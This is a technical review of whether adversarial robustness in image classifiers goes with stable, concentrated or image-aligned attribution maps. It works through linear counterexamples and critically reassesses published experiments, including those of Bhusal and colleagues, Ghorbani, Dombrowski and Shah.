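Suppose a two-class model classifies images the size of those in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Its score is a weighted sum, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. The model predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The margin is the score's distance from zero.

As in any linear model, the gradient map is simply the list of weights and never changes, so no map could be more stable.

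Now let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. If no pixel value runs into 0 or 1, the score falls by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

The attack changes the class of any input with a margin below 0.96. If most test pictures have margins that small, adversarial accuracy is poor, however good the stability score is. Random noise would not reveal this either. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the model's score typically moves by about 0.017.

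Integrated Gradients gives pixel i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the reference input. Under the attack, each pixel's score moves by only 0.0003, and the Euclidean distance between the two maps is 0.017. But the absolute changes add up to 0.96, exactly the change in the model's output. With a fixed reference, completeness guarantees at least this much movement for any model and any changed input x̃:

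$$\|IG(\tilde{x}) - IG(x)\|_1 \ \ge\ |f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)|$$

where the subscript 1 marks the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. If no allowed change moved the Integrated Gradients map by as much as the margin in this distance, no allowed change could alter the prediction.

So one narrow kind of stability does guarantee robustness. It must hold in the worst case over all allowed changes, and it must be measured on unscaled maps. Rank correlations, SSIM and top-k overlap discard the total that the guarantee depends on. With Euclidean distance instead of L1 distance, the maps would have to be about 55 times more stable to give the same guarantee, because the L1 norm of 3,072 numbers can be √3072 times their Euclidean norm.

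*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* proves a related theorem for one-layer models with a convex loss. Adversarial training of these models is equivalent to training on the ordinary loss plus a stability term. The term is the largest sum of absolute attributions that Integrated Gradients can give when it compares the loss at x with the loss at a point within ε of x. At the worst such point, completeness makes this sum equal to the rise in loss that the attacker causes. The theorem is correct, but its stability term nearly restates vulnerability. It uses the altered input as the reference, whereas a user would normally compare two maps that share a fixed reference.

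### An unstable map on a robust model

For the opposite case, keep the linear score and take an input with a margin of 1. The worst allowed change still leaves a margin of 0.036. Then add a small, fast ripple that depends on a single pixel, x₁:

$$h(x) = f(x) + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_1)$$

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so the ripple keeps the score within 0.01 of f. The margin therefore stays above 0.02, and no allowed change can alter the prediction. This proof certifies the model's robustness at that input. The same argument works for any score whose margin stays above 0.02 under attack.

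The gradient with respect to x₁ is now

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_1} = w_1 + 10\cos(1000\,x_1)$$

The gradient for x₁ swings from about +10 to about −10 when x₁ moves by π/1000, or roughly 0.003, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file. Every other pixel keeps a gradient of 0.01 in size. The map's concentration also changes sharply, as x₁'s share of the total falls from about a quarter at the top of the swing to 0.03% halfway through.

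The ripple has little effect on Integrated Gradients for the same model. The ripple depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets all of its attribution, which by completeness equals 0.01 × (sin 1000x₁ − sin 1000x′₁). The ripple can therefore change the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ by at most 0.02, although it can change the gradient with respect to x₁ by 20.

Even 0.02 can matter for some measures. No other pixel in this model scores more than 0.01, so x₁ can move into and out of first place in the ranking. Top-1 overlap would then be zero, while a Spearman correlation over all 3,072 pixels would stay above 0.99.

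SmoothGrad would remove the ripple completely if it averaged over infinitely many noisy copies. With 50 copies and noise of 10% of the pixel range, it would typically leave a gradient of about 1 on x₁, which is still a hundred times larger than the gradient on any other pixel. Whether this robust model appears stable therefore depends on the attribution method, the distance and the number of copies.

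### The same label and picture with a different map

Trained networks can behave much like a classifier with a sine wave added. In the experiments that produced the truck example, Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that altered its map as much as possible without altering the label. Each search aimed to lower the scores of the top pixels, move the map's centre of mass, or draw attribution to a chosen region, such as the cloud above the truck. It took 300 small steps and kept the most altered map among the images whose label had not changed.

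On the 512 ImageNet photographs, the first two searches changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size, without significantly changing the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the main methods to manipulate, but it was still vulnerable because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They started from a picture x and looked for an altered copy x̃ that made this sum small:

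$$\|e(\tilde{x}) - e_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the map e towards the target, the second keeps all of the network's outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between them. For each of six attribution methods, they ran the search on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the map of another photograph as the target, so a picture of a dog could end up with the map of a cat. Every prediction stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. In one demonstration, the map contained a readable sentence stating that it had been manipulated.

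These results show that a map can change even when the output stays nearly constant. They do not show that robust networks have unstable maps, because both groups attacked ordinarily trained networks, whose labels are usually easy to change too. Two other findings address the question more directly. Levine and colleagues observed that standard adversarial training did not make maps robust. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a training method that made maps easier to manipulate without changing robustness to label attacks.

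Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network for the instability, not the attribution method. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one, and that sensitivity has changed between the two.

### How curvature makes a map unstable

The gradient changes from one input to the next only if the score curves. For a small change δ,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx \nabla^2 f(x)\,\delta$$

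where ∇²f, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. In a linear model these are all zero, which is why the map in the first counterexample never moves. In the second, the ripple's second derivative reaches 10,000.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same idea geometrically. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to change the map but not the output moves along this surface. If the surface is flat, the gradient keeps its direction, and if it bends sharply, a short move can turn the gradient a long way. Writing n(x) for the gradient scaled to length 1, they prove that

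$$\|n(\tilde{x}) - n(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(\tilde{x}, x)$$

where λ_max is the sharpest bend of the surface near x and d is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two pictures that look identical may be far apart in the sense that matters here.

ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The theorem therefore replaces each ReLU with a smooth version called softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^{βz}), which approaches ReLU as β grows. For a given network, the bound on λ_max is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives a better guarantee.

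Dombrowski and colleagues used this to protect maps. They lowered β only when computing the map, which made the maps much harder to manipulate. They left the classifier itself unchanged, so its predictions and adversarial accuracy stayed the same. But the map now describes a smoothed copy of the network, so its greater stability is not evidence that the original network became safer.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives an explicit limit on how much the gradient map of a one-layer model can change. Let the score be f(x) = a(s), where s = w·x is a weighted sum and a is a smooth function.

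1. By the chain rule, the gradient map is a′(s)w. Between x and x̃ it therefore moves by |a′(s̃) − a′(s)| ‖w‖.
2. By the mean value theorem, a′(s̃) − a′(s) = a″(ξ)(s̃ − s) for some ξ between s and s̃.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |s̃ − s| = |w·(x̃ − x)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x̃ − x‖.

Together these give

$$\|\nabla f(\tilde{x}) - \nabla f(x)\| \le \Big(\sup_z |a''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|^2\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|$$

The ripple in the second counterexample is itself a one-layer model, with a(s) = 0.01 sin s and a weight of 1,000 on x₁. Its gradient can change by at most 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000 per unit change in x₁. When x₁ moves by π/1000, this bound allows the gradient to change by 31, and the actual change is 20.

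Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound for Integrated Gradients, which also grows with the distance from the reference. If x₁ is 1 away from its reference value, the bound allows the ripple's attribution to change by about 5,010 per unit, but by completeness the true maximum is 10. High curvature therefore does not prove that a map is unstable, although low curvature does guarantee a stable one.

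The one-layer case also leaves out the most important kind of instability, a change in the relative importance of the pixels. Its gradient map is always a multiple of w, so only the map's magnitude can change. Attribution can move from a truck to a cloud only if the network has at least two units with different weights, so that influence can shift from one to the other.

Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, the change that most disturbs the map also most disturbs the prediction. In a deeper network, these two changes can point in different directions. They measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found them close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also almost perpendicular, so this suggests that the two weaknesses are unrelated in that network, rather than opposed. If so, an evaluator who attacks the label would learn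 little about where the map is fragile.

### Curvature also affects robustness

Curvature helps attackers of the label as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate the loss near an input by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the class, G the length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature of the loss. Under this approximation, the smallest successful change r* satisfies

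$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{G}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{G^2}} - 1\right)$$

With c = G = 1, the guaranteed distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, 1/2 when ν = 4, and 1/3 when ν = 12. It shrinks because a loss that curves upwards reaches the threshold sooner than one that rises in a straight line.

A flatter loss therefore tends to make both the prediction and the loss-gradient map harder to change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether curvature causes vulnerability or only accompanies it. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a curvature penalty instead of adversarial examples, and its accuracy under PGD rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. So reducing curvature accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though perhaps not all. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise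 found that the curvature of the activation function, which also appears in the one-layer bound, affects robustness.

This common cause does not apply to either counterexample. The linear score has no curvature, but its 3,072 small gradients add up to a large change in the output. The ripple has enormous curvature over a tiny distance. From the top of a ripple, the sine starts rising again after x₁ has moved by 0.003, and it never lowers the score by more than 0.02. A quadratic approximation at the same point would wrongly predict that the score falls from 1 to zero once x₁ has moved by 0.014, well within the attacker's limit of 8/255, or 0.031.

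The common cause also concerns the loss, but many attribution maps explain a logit. A flat loss cannot guarantee stable logit maps, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the maps but not the loss (Srinivas and Fleuret use this in their argument).

### Alignment and the distance to the decision boundary

Robust networks often have maps that look more like the picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with an exact result for linear models. Let the score be z·x, with no constant term, so that the decision boundary is where z·x = 0. The shortest way to the boundary is straight along z, and its length is

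$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z \cdot x|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the picture x and its gradient map z. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment of the map with the picture. In a linear model, alignment and robustness at x are thus the same number.

For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. If the weights are proportional to (3, 4), the map matches the input perfectly and the boundary is 5 away. With weights (0, 1), the distance is 4. With weights (4, −3), the map is perpendicular to the input, so the input lies on the boundary and the distance is zero.

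However, a model can resist a typical attack with little resemblance between its map and the picture. For the 3,072-pixel linear model above and a picture in which every value is 0.5, an attack that changes each pixel by 8/255 fails whenever |cos θ| exceeds 0.063. At that level, a person would probably see no likeness between the map and the picture.

With a constant term b, the distance becomes |z·x + b| / ‖z‖, which can exceed the alignment by up to |b| / ‖z‖. Shifting all pixel values by a constant and correcting b to match, as in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment, changes the alignment but not the classifier or its robustness.

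The identity extends to ReLU networks without constant terms. In such a network, doubling the input doubles every logit, so each logit equals x·∇f(x), as in a linear model. For the identity to hold, the map must be the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and its nearest rival's, and the distance must come from a linear approximation of the network. Most real networks have constant terms. For these, Etmann and colleagues prove that the approximate distance is at most the alignment plus a remainder, so a large distance requires either good alignment or a large remainder.

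Across the networks they trained, typical alignment rose with typical robustness, although it eventually levelled off on handwritten digits. Within a single network, alignment and robustness were closely related across images of handwritten digits but not visibly correlated across ImageNet images, where the networks are much less linear. The alignment of one photograph's map is therefore a poor guide to how hard that photograph is to attack.

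Alignment also differs from stability and concentration. In a linear model, the gradient map is the same for every image, but its alignment with the image varies.

### Why a limit on each pixel favours concentrated maps

For concentration, the link with robustness comes from the form of the attacker's limit. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* derives it for a linear model. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the loss be ℓ(−y w·x), where ℓ never decreases. A confident correct answer makes y w·x large and the loss small. An attacker who can move each feature by ε does the most damage by moving every feature against the sign of its weight, which means choosing δ = −yε sign(w). Since w·sign(w) is the sum of the absolute weights, the worst-case loss is

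$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = \ell\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

Adversarial training therefore adds a penalty of ε for every unit of absolute weight, similar to the L1 penalty that statisticians use to push unneeded weights to zero. This penalty is inside the loss, however, so it matters little for examples that the model still classifies confidently after the attack.

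Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1, and the product of the label y and one feature averages 0.3. A weight of 3.33 on this feature gives an average margin of 1, which the attacker can reduce by 0.33 to 0.67. If the model instead uses 100 weak features, each averaging 0.05 when multiplied by y, it needs a total weight of 20 for the same margin. The attacker can then reduce the margin by 2, to −1. Using the weak features as well as the strong one helps in ordinary training, because the noise in many independent features averages out, but under attack the weak features lose more margin than they add.

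The effect is visible in a single training step. In gradient descent with a step size of 1, the weight of feature i changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \ell'(\cdot)\,\big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\big)$$

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the attacked input. If the loss is convex and the feature is independent of the others given the label, a positive weight shrinks on average whenever the feature's strength is below ε. The theorem describes the expected change in one step and not the weights at the end of training. As the weights of weak features approach zero, the gradient map concentrates on the strong ones. So does the Integrated Gradients map, because in a one-layer model a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution.

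A robust linear model's map still need not be concentrated. If all features are equally strong and stronger than ε, spreading the weight evenly leaves the same average margin under attack as putting it all on one feature. A concentrated map does not guarantee robustness either. If all the weight in the first counterexample were moved onto a single pixel, giving it a weight of 30.72, the map would be as concentrated as possible, but a change of 8/255 to that pixel would still move the score by 0.96.

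Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study a close relative of adversarial training in which the amount of data and the width of the network grow while ε and the penalty on large weights shrink together. Several classifiers may be equally accurate in this limit. They prove that training then favours those that minimise

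$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient map over the data distribution μ. The second is a constant α times [f], a measure of the network's complexity. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the first term is the L1 norm of w.

The theorem does not cover deep networks or the usual form of adversarial training with the usual loss, although Lunk and colleagues obtained similar results with both forms in their experiments. The theorem also concerns the L1 norm, which does not itself measure concentration. Halving every gradient halves the norm but leaves the entropy and the Gini index unchanged.

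The preference for concentrated maps depends on the attacker's limit applying to each pixel separately. If the limit applies to the Euclidean size of the whole change, a linear model's worst-case loss contains ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₁. For two equally strong features whose weights sum to 1, the Euclidean norm is 1 when one feature has all the weight and 0.71 when they share it equally, so the model does better under attack by spreading its weight. Consistent with this, Lunk and colleagues found that training against Euclidean attacks did not make gradient maps more concentrated.

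## What does adversarial training do to attribution maps?

Adversarial training makes a network's gradient maps more concentrated and, by most measures, more stable. It also raises adversarial accuracy, as intended. If these changes in the maps always accompany higher adversarial accuracy, an evaluator who already knows a network's adversarial accuracy would learn little from its maps.

Researchers first noticed by eye that structures from the picture reappeared in the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks. Etmann and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues, who made this observation and called it an unexpected benefit. The effect does not depend on adversarial training. Etmann and colleagues found that maps align better with the pictures as robustness rises, and they used no adversarial examples in training. Instead, they penalized the size of the loss gradient while training 16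 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuning seven copies of an ImageNet network. They varied the strength of the penalty to make some networks harder to attack than others.

### Three kinds of training compared

Bhusal and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements, using Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). For each dataset they trained one network in the ordinary way, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and a smoothing block. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps near the input, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result back to the original maps.

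They averaged every map score over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly, so no network had an easier set. In the table, ROS is relative output stability, for which lower values are better, and IG is Integrated Gradients:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Gini, gradient | Gini, IG | ROS, gradient | ROS, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 11.03 | 7.26 |
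| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.88 | 5.60 |
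| | With smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised the Gini index on every dataset and with both methods. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the index rose from 0.49 to 0.68. An index of 0.49 corresponds to attribution spread evenly over 51% of the pixels, and 0.68 to attribution spread evenly over 32%. Concentration and robustness both increased least on ImageNette, perhaps because its training attack could change each pixel by only 1/255, compared with 0.1 for the other two datasets.

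The Gini results agree with older ones. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* reported that adversarial training raised the Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST, the same gain as in the table, and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. Training with an L1 penalty on the weights instead raised it by only 0.008 and 0.022. For logistic regression on tabular data, the L1 penalty did almost as well as adversarial training. Both raised the index by 0.06 on a mushroom dataset, while on a spam email dataset the penalty raised it by 0.15 and adversarial training by 0.17. These tabular results don't show that concentration is independent of robustness, because the L1 norm of a linear model's weights also determines how far an attacker can move its score.

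To measure stability, Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to each image, kept the noisy copies whose prediction did not change, and compared the maps by SSIM. The ordinary network had the least stable maps on every dataset. Adversarial training made them more stable, and smoothing increased stability further, most of all on ImageNette.

The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. The ROAD score here measures how much the output falls as the top pixels are removed. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.20 to 0.23 for the gradient and from 0.42 to 0.49 for Integrated Gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell by 0.01 for both methods. Song and colleagues found that ROAD gives higher scores to blurry maps, so cleaner-looking maps could score slightly higher without being more faithful.

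The figures for accuracy under attack also need caution. Bhusal and colleagues give 0.1 as the bound for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and state no separate bound for testing. If they tested at 0.1, their model's 54.3% accuracy would exceed the 46% reported by Mądry and colleagues, despite allowing image changes more than three times as large. Either they tested with a smaller bound, or PGD, the only attack they ran, missed many changes that would have fooled the model. The large gap between ordinary and adversarial training is probably real, but the exact accuracies may be wrong.

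### Why one stability score got worse

Adversarial training worsened relative output stability, however. On CIFAR-10 the gradient's score rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where higher is worse, and scores also worsened on the other datasets and for Integrated Gradients. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has a hidden drawback, because maps may fluctuate even when the logits hardly change.

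However, the score divides the percentage change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training is meant to make outputs change less. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) measured the gradients of the logits directly and found that they were smaller than in an ordinary network for almost all the defences tested, which included adversarial training.

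A smaller denominator can worsen the score while the map becomes steadier. Treating the published averages as if they came from a single image, the CIFAR-10 figures imply

$$\frac{\text{map change, adversarial}}{\text{map change, ordinary}} = \frac{2.55}{2.33}\times\frac{\text{logit change, adversarial}}{\text{logit change, ordinary}}$$

The adversarially trained network's attribution map changed more than the ordinary network's only if its logits changed at least 91% as much. If its logits changed half as much, its map changed 45% less.

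The numerator also disadvantages adversarially trained networks, because it computes the percentage change separately for each pixel. If four pixels each have a score of 0.25 and every score rises by 0.01, each pixel changes by 4% and the Euclidean norm of the percentage changes is 0.08. In a concentrated map with scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the same increase changes three pixels by 100%, and the norm is 1.73, about 22 times as large. A training method that concentrates maps can therefore worsen this score even if no pixel's attribution changes by a larger amount than before.

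Bhusal and colleagues do not rule out either explanation because they do not report the map change and the logit change separately. Their SSIM results suggest that the maps became steadier, but the SSIM test used random noise and is not directly comparable to the other test. They could settle the question by comparing the networks' maps at changed inputs that move the logits by the same amount, using a distance measure that near-zero pixels cannot dominate.

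Some of the differences are also very small. The paper gives two values, 4.36 and 4.16, for Integrated Gradients on what appears to be the same smoothed CIFAR-10 network. They differ by 0.20, almost as much as the 0.23 by which adversarial training worsened the score. Smoothing, which Bhusal and colleagues present as the remedy, improved the gradient's score on CIFAR-10 by only 0.01. It did not bring any score in the table above back to the level of ordinary training, although the 4.16 for Integrated Gradients would be slightly better than the ordinary network's 4.25.

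The ratio is poor evidence that adversarial training makes maps unstable, though it can still be useful to someone who wants maps to change in proportion to outputs.

### Trust rose while accuracy fell

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The maps came from all three networks and covered 20 pictures, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10. The students did not know which network had produced which map. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

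| Statement | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Average trust rose by about one point with adversarial training, while the networks' error rate on unaltered test images roughly doubled, from 10.1% to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 9.1% to 19.5% on CIFAR-10.

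The students could not have known this, because a few maps do not reveal a network's error rate. Their comments suggest they were judging the maps by appearance. They often called the ordinary network's maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object.

On ordinary pictures, the networks the students trusted more were more likely to be wrong. Those networks were adversarially trained, so they arguably deserved more trust where attackers are a concern, but the students had no information about robustness either. Trust ratings of this kind measure how convincing a map looks, and a developer could raise them while making the model less accurate. A study of whether maps help people trust the right predictions would have to include wrong predictions and check whether people trusted those less.

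### Do robust networks' maps mark the right features?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a variant of ROAR called DiffROAR. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two altered datasets, one with only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other with only the bottom k%. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-k% accuracy from the top-k% accuracy. A positive result means the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than those with small gradients.

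For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept, the pixels that the gradient marked as most important were less useful than the ones it marked as least important. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels marked as most important were more useful, and their advantage grew with the size of the attack used in training. In simpler networks with ordinary training, the gradient's ranking did reasonably well on photographs of house numbers but no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST.

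Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original one. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each image had two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other a square pattern that was the same for both classes. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

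Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", meaning that the map also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures. When they always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' maps marked it correctly.

A small example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an input has five slots, one of which holds +1 or −1 while the rest hold 0, and the class is the sign of the nonzero value. A model that adds up the slots is always right. But its gradient is 1 in every slot, so the map marks the four empty slots as strongly as the full one. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have this flaw even when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin, and the networks they trained on such data had it too. (Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference would give the full slot all the credit in this example, so the flaw belongs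 partly to the plain gradient.)

In this experiment, the ordinary network had a misleading map, but it relied on the right feature and was as accurate as the robust one. If an evaluator had used the maps to measure safety, as proposed, the ordinary network's lower score would have reflected its lack of adversarial training, not a tendency to make mistakes.

### Which methods and which kinds of robustness

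The improvement does not extend to every attribution method. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) used nine attribution methods to compare five ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. They checked whether each map's highest point fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and whether a box derived from the map overlapped the hand-drawn one. Both tests assume that a good network relies on the object and not the background.

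Robust networks scored significantly higher with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. There was no significant difference with Grad-CAM and a closely related method, or with four methods that mask parts of the image, including LIME. An evaluator who used Grad-CAM would therefore have seen little of the improvement found with the plain gradient.

Nourelahi and colleagues also found a problem similar to the one with relative output stability. Their Deletion test rewards a small area under the curve of the class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and their Insertion test rewards a large area as the same pixels are added. Robust networks scored better on Deletion and ordinary networks scored better on Insertion, whatever the attribution method, probably because less confident networks have lower curves in both tests. On correctly classified images, average confidence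 was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the Deletion score, so these scores reflect the networks' outputs more than the attribution maps.

The study also included two networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes clean and adversarial images. They kept about 77% accuracy on clean images and reached 69% and 74% under a seven-step PGD attack, compared with 36% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. But their maps located objects less accurately than the adversarially trained network's maps, though more accurately than the ordinary network's.

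The AdvProp networks lose only 3 to 8 points under attack and no clean accuracy, probably because the attack was weak. Their true robustness may lie between that of the other two kinds of network, as their maps would suggest. In that case, an evaluator could have used the maps to correct the robustness measurement, but a stronger attack could have provided the same correction. If the attack results are right, however, map quality does not simply follow robustness.

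The kind of robustness also matters. Real photographs lie on the data manifold, a thin part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look meaningful when a network is more robust to changes that leave the manifold than to changes that stay on it. Suppose two pixels are equal in every real image. Raising both by the same amount gives another real image, but raising one and lowering the other by that amount does not. If the second change does not affect the network's output, the output's derivatives with respect to the two pixels must be equal, so the two pixels have equal values in the gradient map, as they do in a real image.

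Srinivas and Bordt found that networks trained with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or PGD adversarial training were more robust to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes that stay on it. This off-manifold robustness correlated well with how closely the networks' gradients resembled those of generative models. Srinivas and Bordt also distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect gradients and accuracy differently. Adversarial accuracy does not distinguish off-manifold from on-manifold changes, so two networks with the same adversarial accuracy could differ in how readable their maps are.

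### Training for better maps to gain robustness

If robust networks have clearer maps, perhaps training a network to have clearer maps would make it robust. Noack and colleagues tried this by adding two terms to the ordinary loss L:

$$L(x,y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla f_y(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|\nabla f_y(x)\|_2$$

Here f_y is the logit of the correct class and I(x) is a target map. The first added term pulls the gradient towards the direction of the target, the second keeps the gradient small, and λ_d and λ_m set their strengths. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with the attack allowed to change each pixel value by 8/255:

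| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial | 90.3 | 25.4 |
| Penalty on the size of all logit gradients | 85.4 | 2.5 |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| The same targets with shuffled pixels | 85.7 | 1.9 |
| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.4 | 1.8 |

Matching the robust network's maps helped much more than just shrinking the gradients. But maps from an ordinary network worked no better as targets than shuffled ones, so most of the gain seems to come from copying a network that was already robust. When the target maps came from a network with stronger adversarial training, accuracy under attack reached 18.8%, compared with 38.4% for that kind of adversarial training itself.

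Noack and colleagues reply that their method does more than copy the robust network that supplies its targets, because SmoothGrad targets worked better than plain gradient targets from the same network (14.3% against 8.2%). In their hardest test on handwritten digits, their method slightly beat adversarial training (11.5% against 10.9%). However, the adversarial training used Euclidean attacks, while the test limited the change to each pixel.

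The evaluation used 40 steps of PGD with three random restarts, which is a reasonable attack but too weak to support this claim. It averaged the results of the restarts instead of counting an image as misclassified if any of them succeeded. More importantly, the training method directly shapes the gradient of the correct logit, and PGD relies on closely related gradients. An attack that uses no gradients, like the one in AutoAttack, would show whether the networks had become more robust or only harder for PGD to attack.

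Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, used saliency maps instead of an attack to alter training images. They shifted each pixel against the sign of its saliency score and mixed in random noise that faded as training went on. The maps came from another network or, where a dataset included them, from boxes or outlines that people had drawn around the objects.

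Mangla and colleagues tested their method mainly against a weak attack, PGD with only five steps and a bound of at most 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the best version of the method alone still reached only 3.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 2.6% for training on uniform random noise and 61% for PGD training. It did better on CIFAR-100 at the smaller bound of 2/255, with 21% against 13.5% for noise and 40% for PGD training. Combining the method with PGD training raised the CIFAR-10 result from 61.2% to at most 62.7%. Gains of this size under a weak attack do not establish that better maps cause robustness.

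### What robustness leaves unexplained

In the data of Bhusal and colleagues, robustness may explain nearly all the variation in how concentrated gradient maps are. Across their nine networks, the correlation between accuracy under PGD and the gradient's Gini index is 0.99, leaving about 1% of the variation in the Gini index unexplained. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation is 0.76, or 0.92 after subtracting each dataset's average.

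These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the two adversarially trained networks on each dataset are nearly identical in both measures. That leaves little more than three comparisons between ordinary and adversarial training. The link also depends on the attack used in training, since Lunk and colleagues found that training against Euclidean attacks did not concentrate gradient maps. But for image classifiers trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the Gini index of gradient maps probably provides much of the same information as adversarial accuracy.

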